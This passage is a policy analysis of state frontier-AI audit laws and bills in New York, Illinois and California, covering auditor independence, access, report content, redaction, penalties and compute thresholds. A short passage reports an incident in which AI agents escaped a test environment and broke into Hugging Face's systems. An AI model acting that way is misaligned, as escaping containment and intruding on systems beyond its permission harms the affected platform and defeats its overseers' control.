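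Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to enforce the act, write rules and publish a yearly report on AI safety. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the office, which is funded by fees from developers. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, but the office must first find out about the breach.

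### S. 10373 and the "third party verifier"

Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, tried to close that gap seven weeks after the rewrite. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require every large frontier developer to engage a third party verifier each year.

The verifier could not be an affiliate of the developer. Until 2029 the developer could otherwise choose any verifier, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. These rules would let a developer hire a firm that already earns large consulting fees from it, unless a court interpreted "financial stake" to include such fees.

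The verifier's report would cover:

- whether the developer complied with its framework, and any instances where it did not;
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail for someone to assess compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions to its published documents were lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk, risk management or compliance conflict with the verifier's findings.

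The first two items resemble the clause removed from SB 53, except that the New York bill omits the word "substantially", so the verifier would have to report small breaches as well. The other two address weaknesses in laws that rely on self-reporting. If a developer announced that its filter stops 95 percent of dangerous requests and the verifier found records showing that it stops only 80 percent, the verifier would have to report the discrepancy. As in California's July draft, the verifier would not have to assess whether the framework was good enough.

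Developers would have to give the verifier unredacted versions of everything they had published under the act or submitted to the state office, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The office and the Attorney General could inspect the full report on request, but the public could not obtain it through a records request. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days, which gives the developer less chance to soften bad news. The summary would have to leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, and the developer would have to link to it.

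By July 2028 the state office would have to write rules for accrediting verifiers. Applicants would need expertise in corporate compliance and in the safety of frontier models, and a way to handle conflicts of interest. The office could withdraw accreditation, and could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for some time after they leave the verifier. It would also set the minimum access that developers must give verifiers. From 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work. The bill makes no exception if the office has accredited nobody by then, so delays at the office could leave developers unable to comply. A developer that violated the verification section would face the same maximum penalties, $1 million and $3 million, as for breaking its framework.

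To address the shortage of auditors, SB 53's abandoned clause would have delayed audits in California until 2030, while New York's S. 10373 would start audits soon after enactment and delay only accreditation. New York's approach would give auditors practice and the state some reports to learn from before it writes its rules, though the first reports might be poor.

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Internet and Technology on May 15, 2026. It had evidently not become law by November, when the press reported that a newer Gounardes bill would introduce independent examination.

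### RAISE Act 2.0 and Michigan's HB 4668

That newer bill, S. 10731, appeared at the end of October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed "frontier examiners" would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. This sounds closer to an adequacy review than anything in S. 10373, because evaluating a risk assessment requires judging whether its conclusion is right.

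The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, regardless of revenue. It would therefore include developers with nothing yet on sale, which fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. A state office could limit the computing power that developers use for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. An examiner's findings could presumably inform those decisions.

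Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need enough technical knowledge to stop companies from "being able to run circles around them". He cited the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said outside researchers got limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. This example supports a legal right of access more than licensing, because even highly qualified examiners could do little in a few days without the relevant records.

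New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026. Unless legislators pass the bills in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next session.

Michigan's HB 4668, a bill from June 2025, would also require large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety protocols. It had not been enacted by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states that had adopted frontier AI legislation.

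## Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act: the first state audit mandate

Twelve days after New York's S. 10373 went to committee, the Illinois legislature finished passing a bill with the same central idea. Most of the act follows California's SB 53. Its audit clause, Section 10(d), has no counterpart in California or New York law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair, but the auditor checks only whether the developer kept its own promises, and state officials may have trouble obtaining the full report.

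### When the duty begins

The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and need an auditor from about April 1.

The Illinois General Assembly required developers to retain an auditor "annually" but did not say what period the audit must cover or when it must be finished. The duty to follow a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no conduct to check against the framework. A developer that wanted a useful first audit would probably wait until late in the year. A developer that wanted to delay bad news would probably wait too, because the publication deadline runs from the day the developer receives the report, which could be well into 2029.

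### Choosing the auditor

Illinois does not license these auditors. A firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had hired a few safety researchers for earlier projects could probably meet that test. The developer initially decides whether a firm qualifies, but the Attorney General could dispute the choice later. The act penalizes a developer that fails to have an audit "as required by subsection (d)", and an audit by an unqualified firm arguably doesn't meet that requirement.

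Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define the term. Owning shares would plainly count, but it is less clear whether earning large consulting fees from the developer would. The New York bill has the same weakness. The act bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The act contains no penalties for auditors, even for a bad audit.

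### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The access clause does not mention staff interviews or direct use of the model, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that "materials" covers it or negotiate for it in the contract.

In return, the developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, require the auditor to read them on its premises, and require confidentiality.

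These limits are reasonable for material such as a list of ways around a virus filter, but applying them to everything would hinder the audit. Auditors normally keep records that support their conclusions, and without notes they would struggle to defend a finding that the company later disputed. The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which would be hard to reconcile with a total ban on notes. A workable compromise might be to keep the auditor's files in a locked room at the company.

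A developer that withheld documents from its auditor would not automatically face a fine, because refusing access is not on the act's list of punishable failures. The Attorney General would have to argue that an audit done without the necessary documents did not meet the law's requirements. The auditor's report would help, since it must describe what information the auditor reviewed.

### The seven parts of the report

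The report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each, its rationale, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out the rules and given them real authority;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
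- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

SB 1047 would have required something close to the first three and the last. The other three help readers decide how far to trust the verdict. This is useful when a law doesn't specify reasonable or limited assurance, because "substantially complied" could then rest on five release files or on all forty, and the method section should show how many the auditor checked.

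Assessing internal controls requires the most judgement, as it would have under SB 1047. Records of the chief risk officer stopping a release, or of managers overruling the officer, would be good evidence of how much authority the officer really has.

### What the audit catches: an invented example

The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. Besides the framework, that section covers:

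- yearly reviews of the framework and publication of any material change to it;
- transparency reports on new frontier models;
- regular summaries, sent to the state's emergency management agency, of the risks from models used in-house;
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements;
- the limits on redaction.

The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, which the audit does not cover, so the auditor would check it only if the developer's own framework included the same commitment. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked the equivalent duty.

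Section 10(a), like SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor can treat a failure to follow the framework as a breach of the act. But the developer decides what the framework commits it to. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, and the act sets no minimum level of safety for any of them.

Take the virus commitment from the earlier example: a model that scores above 60 percent needs a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests, and written approval before release. Suppose that the developer's own researchers have found, in a study outside the framework, that models scoring 50 percent already give beginners real help. Its year goes like this:

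| Event | What the auditor would conclude |
|---|---|
| March: a model scores 66 percent. Its filter stops 97 percent of dangerous requests, but the risk officer signs three days after the release. | Deviation. The auditor decides whether it is material and, if so, explains it and may recommend a fix, such as software that blocks unapproved releases. |
| May: a model scores 58 percent and goes out with no filter. | Compliant. The promise applies only above 60 percent. |
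| October 1: the developer raises the threshold to 75 percent. | Compliant, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. |
| October 2: a model scores 72 percent and goes out with no filter and no approval. | Apparently compliant with the framework as amended. |
| October 30: the developer publishes the new framework and its justification. | Compliant. |
| November: the developer announces that none of its models gives beginners real help with viruses. | Probably a deviation. The company's own study contradicts the statement. |

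The auditor might well find that this developer substantially complied, with two deviations. Those deviations would not include the May and October releases, which were the most dangerous of the year. The October sequence is allowed because section 10 gives the developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and doesn't require it to delay releases until publication. The developer must give a justification, but the auditor doesn't have to assess whether it is a good one.

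The audit comes closest to an adequacy review when it examines the November announcement, because the ban on misleading statements covers claims about catastrophic risk as well as claims about compliance. An auditor who had found the study would therefore need to compare it with what the company told the public. The developer could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this would be difficult if the people who approved it had read the study. A more careful developer would make no such announcement, and the auditor would then not comment on the weak threshold.

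Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. In an interview for *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he acknowledged that a company could do everything its framework promises, get the evaluator's confirmation, and still release something risky. He would like outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

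The narrower audit still has an advantage. Frameworks are public, so any virologist can read that the threshold is 60 percent and object to it, but nobody outside the company can see when the risk officer signed. The audit supplies information that outsiders cannot get, and leaves debate about thresholds to people who may know more about viruses than an auditor does. This works less well when the evidence that a threshold is too high is an internal study, as here.

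The word "substantially" also allows some breaches to go unreported. The auditor must describe material deviations, but the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework, so a small breach could be unlawful without appearing in the report.

### Who gets to read the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act does not bar the developer from writing the summary itself, whereas New York's S. 10373 would have the verifier publish the summary.

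The developer may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

Officials appear to get no more of the audit report than the public does. They can request access to it, but the act describes that access as "with redactions". On a plain reading, this gives them nothing new, because they already have a redacted copy. However, the section on public records exempts "any unredacted version" of the report that the agency or the Attorney General possesses, along with any of the auditor's working papers they receive. The legislature evidently thought officials might obtain full copies.

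One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the exemption as keeping the full report from the public if the Attorney General obtains it through a lawsuit. Another is to interpret the word "necessary" differently for each copy. A trade secret needs less protection from an official who cannot be forced to release it than from a website's readers, so the Attorney General could argue that the copy provided on request should have fewer redactions. A developer would answer that the act applies the same grounds for redaction to both copies. SB 1047 avoided the problem by giving the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

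The developer must store the complete text while "a frontier model" remains deployed and for another five years, so the full report should still exist if a court orders its release. The act does not require the deployed model to be one that the audit examined, so a company that always has some frontier model deployed might have to keep every report it has ever received.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a compliant report, making a false statement and not following the framework. The developer can be fined even if the violation hurt no one, so one that never hired an auditor would be easier to punish than under SB 1047.

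The penalties are small for the companies covered. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit duty could cover, would pay at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a first violation. The total could be higher if a court counted each unapproved release separately. Three releases might cost $7 million if the court treated the second and third as later violations.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, but it cannot fine anyone over an audit.

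The Attorney General would thus often have to rely on a redacted report when deciding whether to sue. Employees could supply some of the missing information. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that the developer has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it.

### Models below the computing threshold

The audit duty applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. The same disclosure raised a problem for Illinois because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*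 (2026).

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier and that some had used considerably less computation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The Illinois threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but this doesn't bring the models back within the law because, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes those stages too.

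Anthropic would probably still need an auditor. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or even starting to train, a single model above the threshold. The word "most" suggests that some Claude models exceeded it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. The revenue test applies to the whole company and its affiliates, not to each model.

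The auditor would have less to examine, though, because the act requires the framework and transparency reports only for the developer's "frontier models". Suppose the developer in the example also released a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations that scored 70 percent on the virus test, with no filter. The act would not require the framework to cover that model, so the auditor could ignore it.

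The auditor would have a better case for examining smaller models if the framework's wording covered every model. The developer could reply that the act defines a framework as dealing with catastrophic risk, and catastrophic risk as risk from frontier models. On that reading, a promise about smaller models is voluntary, and the state cannot enforce it.

A company with no model above the threshold would have no audit duty, however capable its models were. If algorithms keep improving, a large and profitable developer could reach that position without trying to avoid the law. The act may also leave a gap for models that learn from the output of larger ones, because it does not expressly count the computation the larger model used to produce the training data.

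McCandlish argues that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone will miss capable models and that it left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have been reportable in Illinois, because the act's definition of a critical safety incident requires death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

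Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and help better-funded rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the threshold was about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models, but that estimate fits poorly with what Anthropic disclosed four days later.

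His objection has little force against the Illinois audit. A lower computing threshold would leave the $500 million revenue test in place, so small developers would still need no auditor. But they would have to publish a short transparency report for each new model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The legislature would have to make the change, because the act gives the agency no power to adjust the threshold. The agency can recommend amendments in its yearly report, first due by January 1, 2029.

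### When a federal audit would do instead

Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the agency has designated on its website. To qualify, the federal text must set incident-reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's, aim to control catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

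The developer then declares that it intends to use the federal route. Illinois treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates Illinois law. The Attorney General could therefore pursue a developer for skipping a federal audit even if federal officials did nothing.

The federal audit described in section 17 differs slightly from the Illinois audit. It would cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", while the Illinois auditor checks compliance with section 10, which doesn't include the incident-reporting duty. An audit of a risk assessment might also examine more closely whether the assessment was right. A federal audit that copied the Illinois one could therefore fail to meet section 17, unless the agency interpreted "substantially equivalent" broadly.

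A federal law that required incident reports but no audits would not qualify, so developers could not use it to avoid the Illinois audit. If Congress passed the proposed FRONTIER Act, whether it qualified would depend on its audit terms. Section 17 also does not prevent Congress from preempting the Illinois act entirely.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, SB 315. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). Dougherty reports that Republican senators cast the five votes against it.

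Didech argued that the dangers were already real, citing an attack on a municipal water utility in which he said the attackers had used AI. Governor Pritzker said he was acting because Congress and the president had not. The bill was one of eight in a package. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to follow the California and New York approach.

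OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said that "enforceable accountability" matters more as models grow more powerful, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that her company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". OpenAI's stated reasons therefore mainly support uniform state laws, but the audit requirement sets the Illinois act apart from other states' laws.

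The main objections came from trade groups and concerned the audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on May 20 that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance without national standards or certification. The trade association CCIA argued that no credible body of independent auditors existed yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

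TechNet's complaint is only partly right about this audit. An auditor needs no special judgement to see that a signature came three days late, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether three days is a material deviation or whether a risk officer has enough authority.

Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, accepted nearly everything else in the act, calling it "defensible" and close to SB 53, which he had expected Illinois to adopt unchanged (Reed 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). He also complained that the major AI companies were essentially regulating themselves. Other critics in the article said the law created barriers for start-ups. That criticism does not fit the audit well, because the revenue threshold exempts small companies.

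Kudon's point about self-regulation is stronger. Each company writes the framework that its auditor will use, and both developers that publicly backed the bill had frameworks long before it passed. The audit would still make it riskier for developers to ignore those frameworks, and not only in Illinois. California and New York also require large developers to follow their frameworks, and enforcers there will be able to read the Illinois audit reports on the developers' websites.

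## California's SB 813 and AB 1405: approving and registering auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to have an audit. SB 813 allows a state agency to approve expert bodies to assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but lets the developer decide, at least at first, who is competent to do them.

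SB 813 expressly provides that nothing in it requires a company to engage an approved organization, or to undergo an audit, as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California (chaptered text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 has no such disclaimer, but it places duties only on auditors and the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", which is accurate only if it means requirements for auditors.

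### Which work counts as an audit

Both laws apply to a "covered AI audit", an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system or model to comply with state law. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in 2025, the term meant only audits that a state statute required, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. California had no such statute for AI, so the register would have covered no audits. The final definition also includes audits that a company commissions voluntarily.

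If the developer with the virus commitment hires a firm to check whether its risk officer signed before each release, the firm must be on the register from 2029. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, so the signature procedure is a control it needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only asks the model virus questions probably need not register, because it is measuring what the model can do. A tester who checks whether the filter stops 95 percent of dangerous requests is harder to classify. The filter is a system the developer needs to keep its promise, so it would be safer for the tester to register.

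The definition may also cover audits required by Illinois law, since an Illinois auditor would examine many of the same controls. AB 1405 exempts audits required by "any other statute" that becomes operative before AB 1405's own effective dates, and the Illinois audit requirement starts a year before California's registration requirement. But it is unclear whether the exemption extends to other states' statutes.

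### How an organization gets and loses state approval

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish its application requirements and its criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law sets no date for designating the first IVO and does not require the agency to designate any.

An applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant:

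- can assess the risks of an AI system or model in operation, and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- can manage conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on them.

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

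The law doesn't specify how much expertise is enough, so much will depend on how the agency defines these criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in the rules for the people who assess them.

SB 813 describes an IVO's expertise as assessing risk, which goes beyond checking compliance. An IVO could therefore conclude that a 60 percent threshold on the virus test is too high, a question the Illinois audit provision does not require anyone to consider. But the developer would have to hire the IVO first and could limit what it sees, since neither California law gives assessors a right of access. Because the focus is on systems and models, an IVO might also never examine who approves releases, unless it treated the company's decisions as part of the risk.

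The law leaves the procedure for suspending or ending a designation to the agency, which must take six things into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
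- lapses in cybersecurity.

Starting one year after its designation, an IVO must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so officials could learn how an IVO tests for dangerous virus knowledge without learning which models have it.

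### The register of auditors

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the same agency. An auditor must provide its contact details, any accreditations, a list of the California laws under which it audits, and an operating procedure. The procedure must state the standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

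AB 1405 sets no examination or minimum experience for registration. A place on the register therefore tells a developer much less about a firm than a designation under SB 813 would. The conduct rules matter more:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
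- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the company.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company while the audit continues.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The team must together have the skills the audit needs.

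These rules go further than the Illinois ban on "financial interests", which Illinois does not define. A firm that earned large consulting fees from a developer would have trouble arguing that the relationship could not impair its independence, and a firm that designed the developer's release procedure could not audit it. But the legislature relaxed the bill's limits on job offers. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the law allows it as soon as the work is over.

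An auditor must give the company a report covering the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards within that scope. The report must also disclose anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access, such as a developer's refusal to show its filter logs. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, but the auditor must keep it for at least ten years.

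Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own standards. Following those standards also satisfies the reporting rules if their report covers the required subjects. This will make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market than for specialist safety laboratories, which have no comparable professional code.

#### Complaints and sanctions

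Any individual will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. An auditor may not stop its employees from doing so, or retaliate against them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the law. The agency may investigate a complaint and obtain the information it needs, but does not have to. If the complaint concerns an accountant and the agency finds a violation, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate under its existing procedures and report back.

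Other auditors that commit a violation can be removed from the register and referred to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 itself sets no fines, whereas SB 1047 would have fined auditors who deliberately broke its rules.

AB 1405's investigation and removal provisions apply to registered auditors, so the bill has no specific sanction for someone who never registers. The Attorney General could presumably sue that person under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

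The system depends heavily on complaints. Because only the audited company receives the audit report, the people best placed to notice a careless audit work for the auditor or the developer, and a developer has little reason to complain about a flattering report.

Registration may also be expensive for auditors. In August 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If those costs were $5 million a year and only 50 firms registered, the agency would have to charge each firm $100,000 a year to recover them in full.

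### SB 813's original bargain: certification in return for protection from lawsuits

An early version of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney took to committee in April 2025, would have had the Attorney General approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and applications, and certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

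Certification was voluntary, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented the legal protection as something developers could earn by meeting the standards. To get it, a developer would have had to show "heightened care", which is more than negligence law normally demands. In theory, the public would have gained safer products in exchange for weaker rights to sue. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could update standards faster while giving companies legal clarity. The design resembles what some theorists call a regulatory market, in which private bodies compete to regulate under government supervision.

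Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported the voluntary approach for preserving flexibility and market incentives. It also warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify that companies are making a good-faith effort.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) supported independent assessment but criticised the legal defence offered in return as far too generous. The defence would have protected both the developer of a certified product and the companies that used it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued either the company or the developer. The committee feared that companies would avoid looking for dangers in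 certified products so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally.

It also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. The bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its approval, which would not have helped people already injured.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such lawsuits, argued that the shield was unnecessary if the certifiers' standards were good, because courts could already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of reasonable care. The shield would matter mainly when the standards were poor, and then injured people would bear the loss. This seems the most persuasive objection, although it doesn't address the developer's wish to know in advance whether a court will accept its precautions.

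Opponents also questioned the interest of the bill's sponsor, Fathom, which told the committee that only a handful of bodies probably had the expertise to qualify and that it was one of them. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy doubted whether any US body other than Fathom could meet the requirements. CalChamber had other objections, including undefined terms such as "significant harm" and the Attorney General's lack of technical expertise.

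### How the protection disappeared

McNerney agreed at the April hearing to replace the defence with a presumption, rebuttable by contrary evidence, that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. This was a large concession, because a person suing for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that even the weaker version would create extra work for the Justice Department and the courts. The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. His reason for dropping the presumption is unclear, but the expected cost is a likelier explanation than the Judiciary Committee's objections to the full defence, since that committee had approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 once he agreed to the presumption.

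The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committee analyses show how the bill changed:

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | What those bodies would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify models and applications | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certify models and applications | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
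| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify models and applications | None specified |
| July 2026, after committee amendments | State agency, on the commission's criteria | Assess whether systems go well beyond legal minimums | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| As enacted | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Removing the shield left the bill without its main incentive. TechNet, which had opposed the original version, complained that the new one lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive, and the enacted law largely relies on that trust.

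The proposed commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and a more demanding one for exceeding it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described IVOs as "super-auditors" who would apply the second set. Those standards would have had to include criteria for judging whether a company's safeguards were adequate, so this version of the bill would have given reviewers a public benchmark.

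CalChamber replied that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to oversee standards for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. Legislators dropped both the commission and its two sets of standards before the bill passed. The agency must now identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. This is a smaller job, but it leaves developers less sure of what an IVO will expect.

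The July committee amendments added the clause on lawsuits. If an AI system causes harm, a court may take into account that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813, but the audit does not decide the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do much the same. The clause may also make some developers hesitate to seek an audit, because an audit that found a weakness could help an injured person show that the company knew about it.

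### Who supported the final laws

Both houses passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Consumer Attorneys and other advocacy groups were still listed as opponents in January, but by July the Assembly committee listed only business groups in opposition. Children Now, Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction were among the supporters.

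OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). It made the same points in CIO Dive as in its own blog post that day: it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, and it saw California's laws as a step towards a national system.

Anthropic was listed in July as neither a supporter nor an opponent, but the committee traced how its general position had hardened. In 2024 the company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought the details needed experimentation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe releases. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, evaluators would publish a review of whether a developer's risk report was rigorous and whether they agreed with its conclusions.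 The proposal also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and pooled funding, so that they would not depend on any one developer. SB 813 is closest to that proposal in providing for the approval of evaluators, but it does not require developers to use one.

Industry groups objected mainly to California having its own system. The Business Software Alliance said it would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. TechNet pointed to similar but different plans in Ohio and Connecticut.

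An industry letter opposing AB 1405 ended up helping both bills. In it, CalChamber, TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors needed credentials, standards and consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee had seen audit duties removed from SB 53 and several other bills, and it concluded from the letter that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit. SB 813 and AB 1405 set some of those rules, but they don't guarantee auditors any customers, and a specialist firm may hesitate to pay for registration and designation while audits remain optional. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that she expected the laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits".

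### Virginia's study

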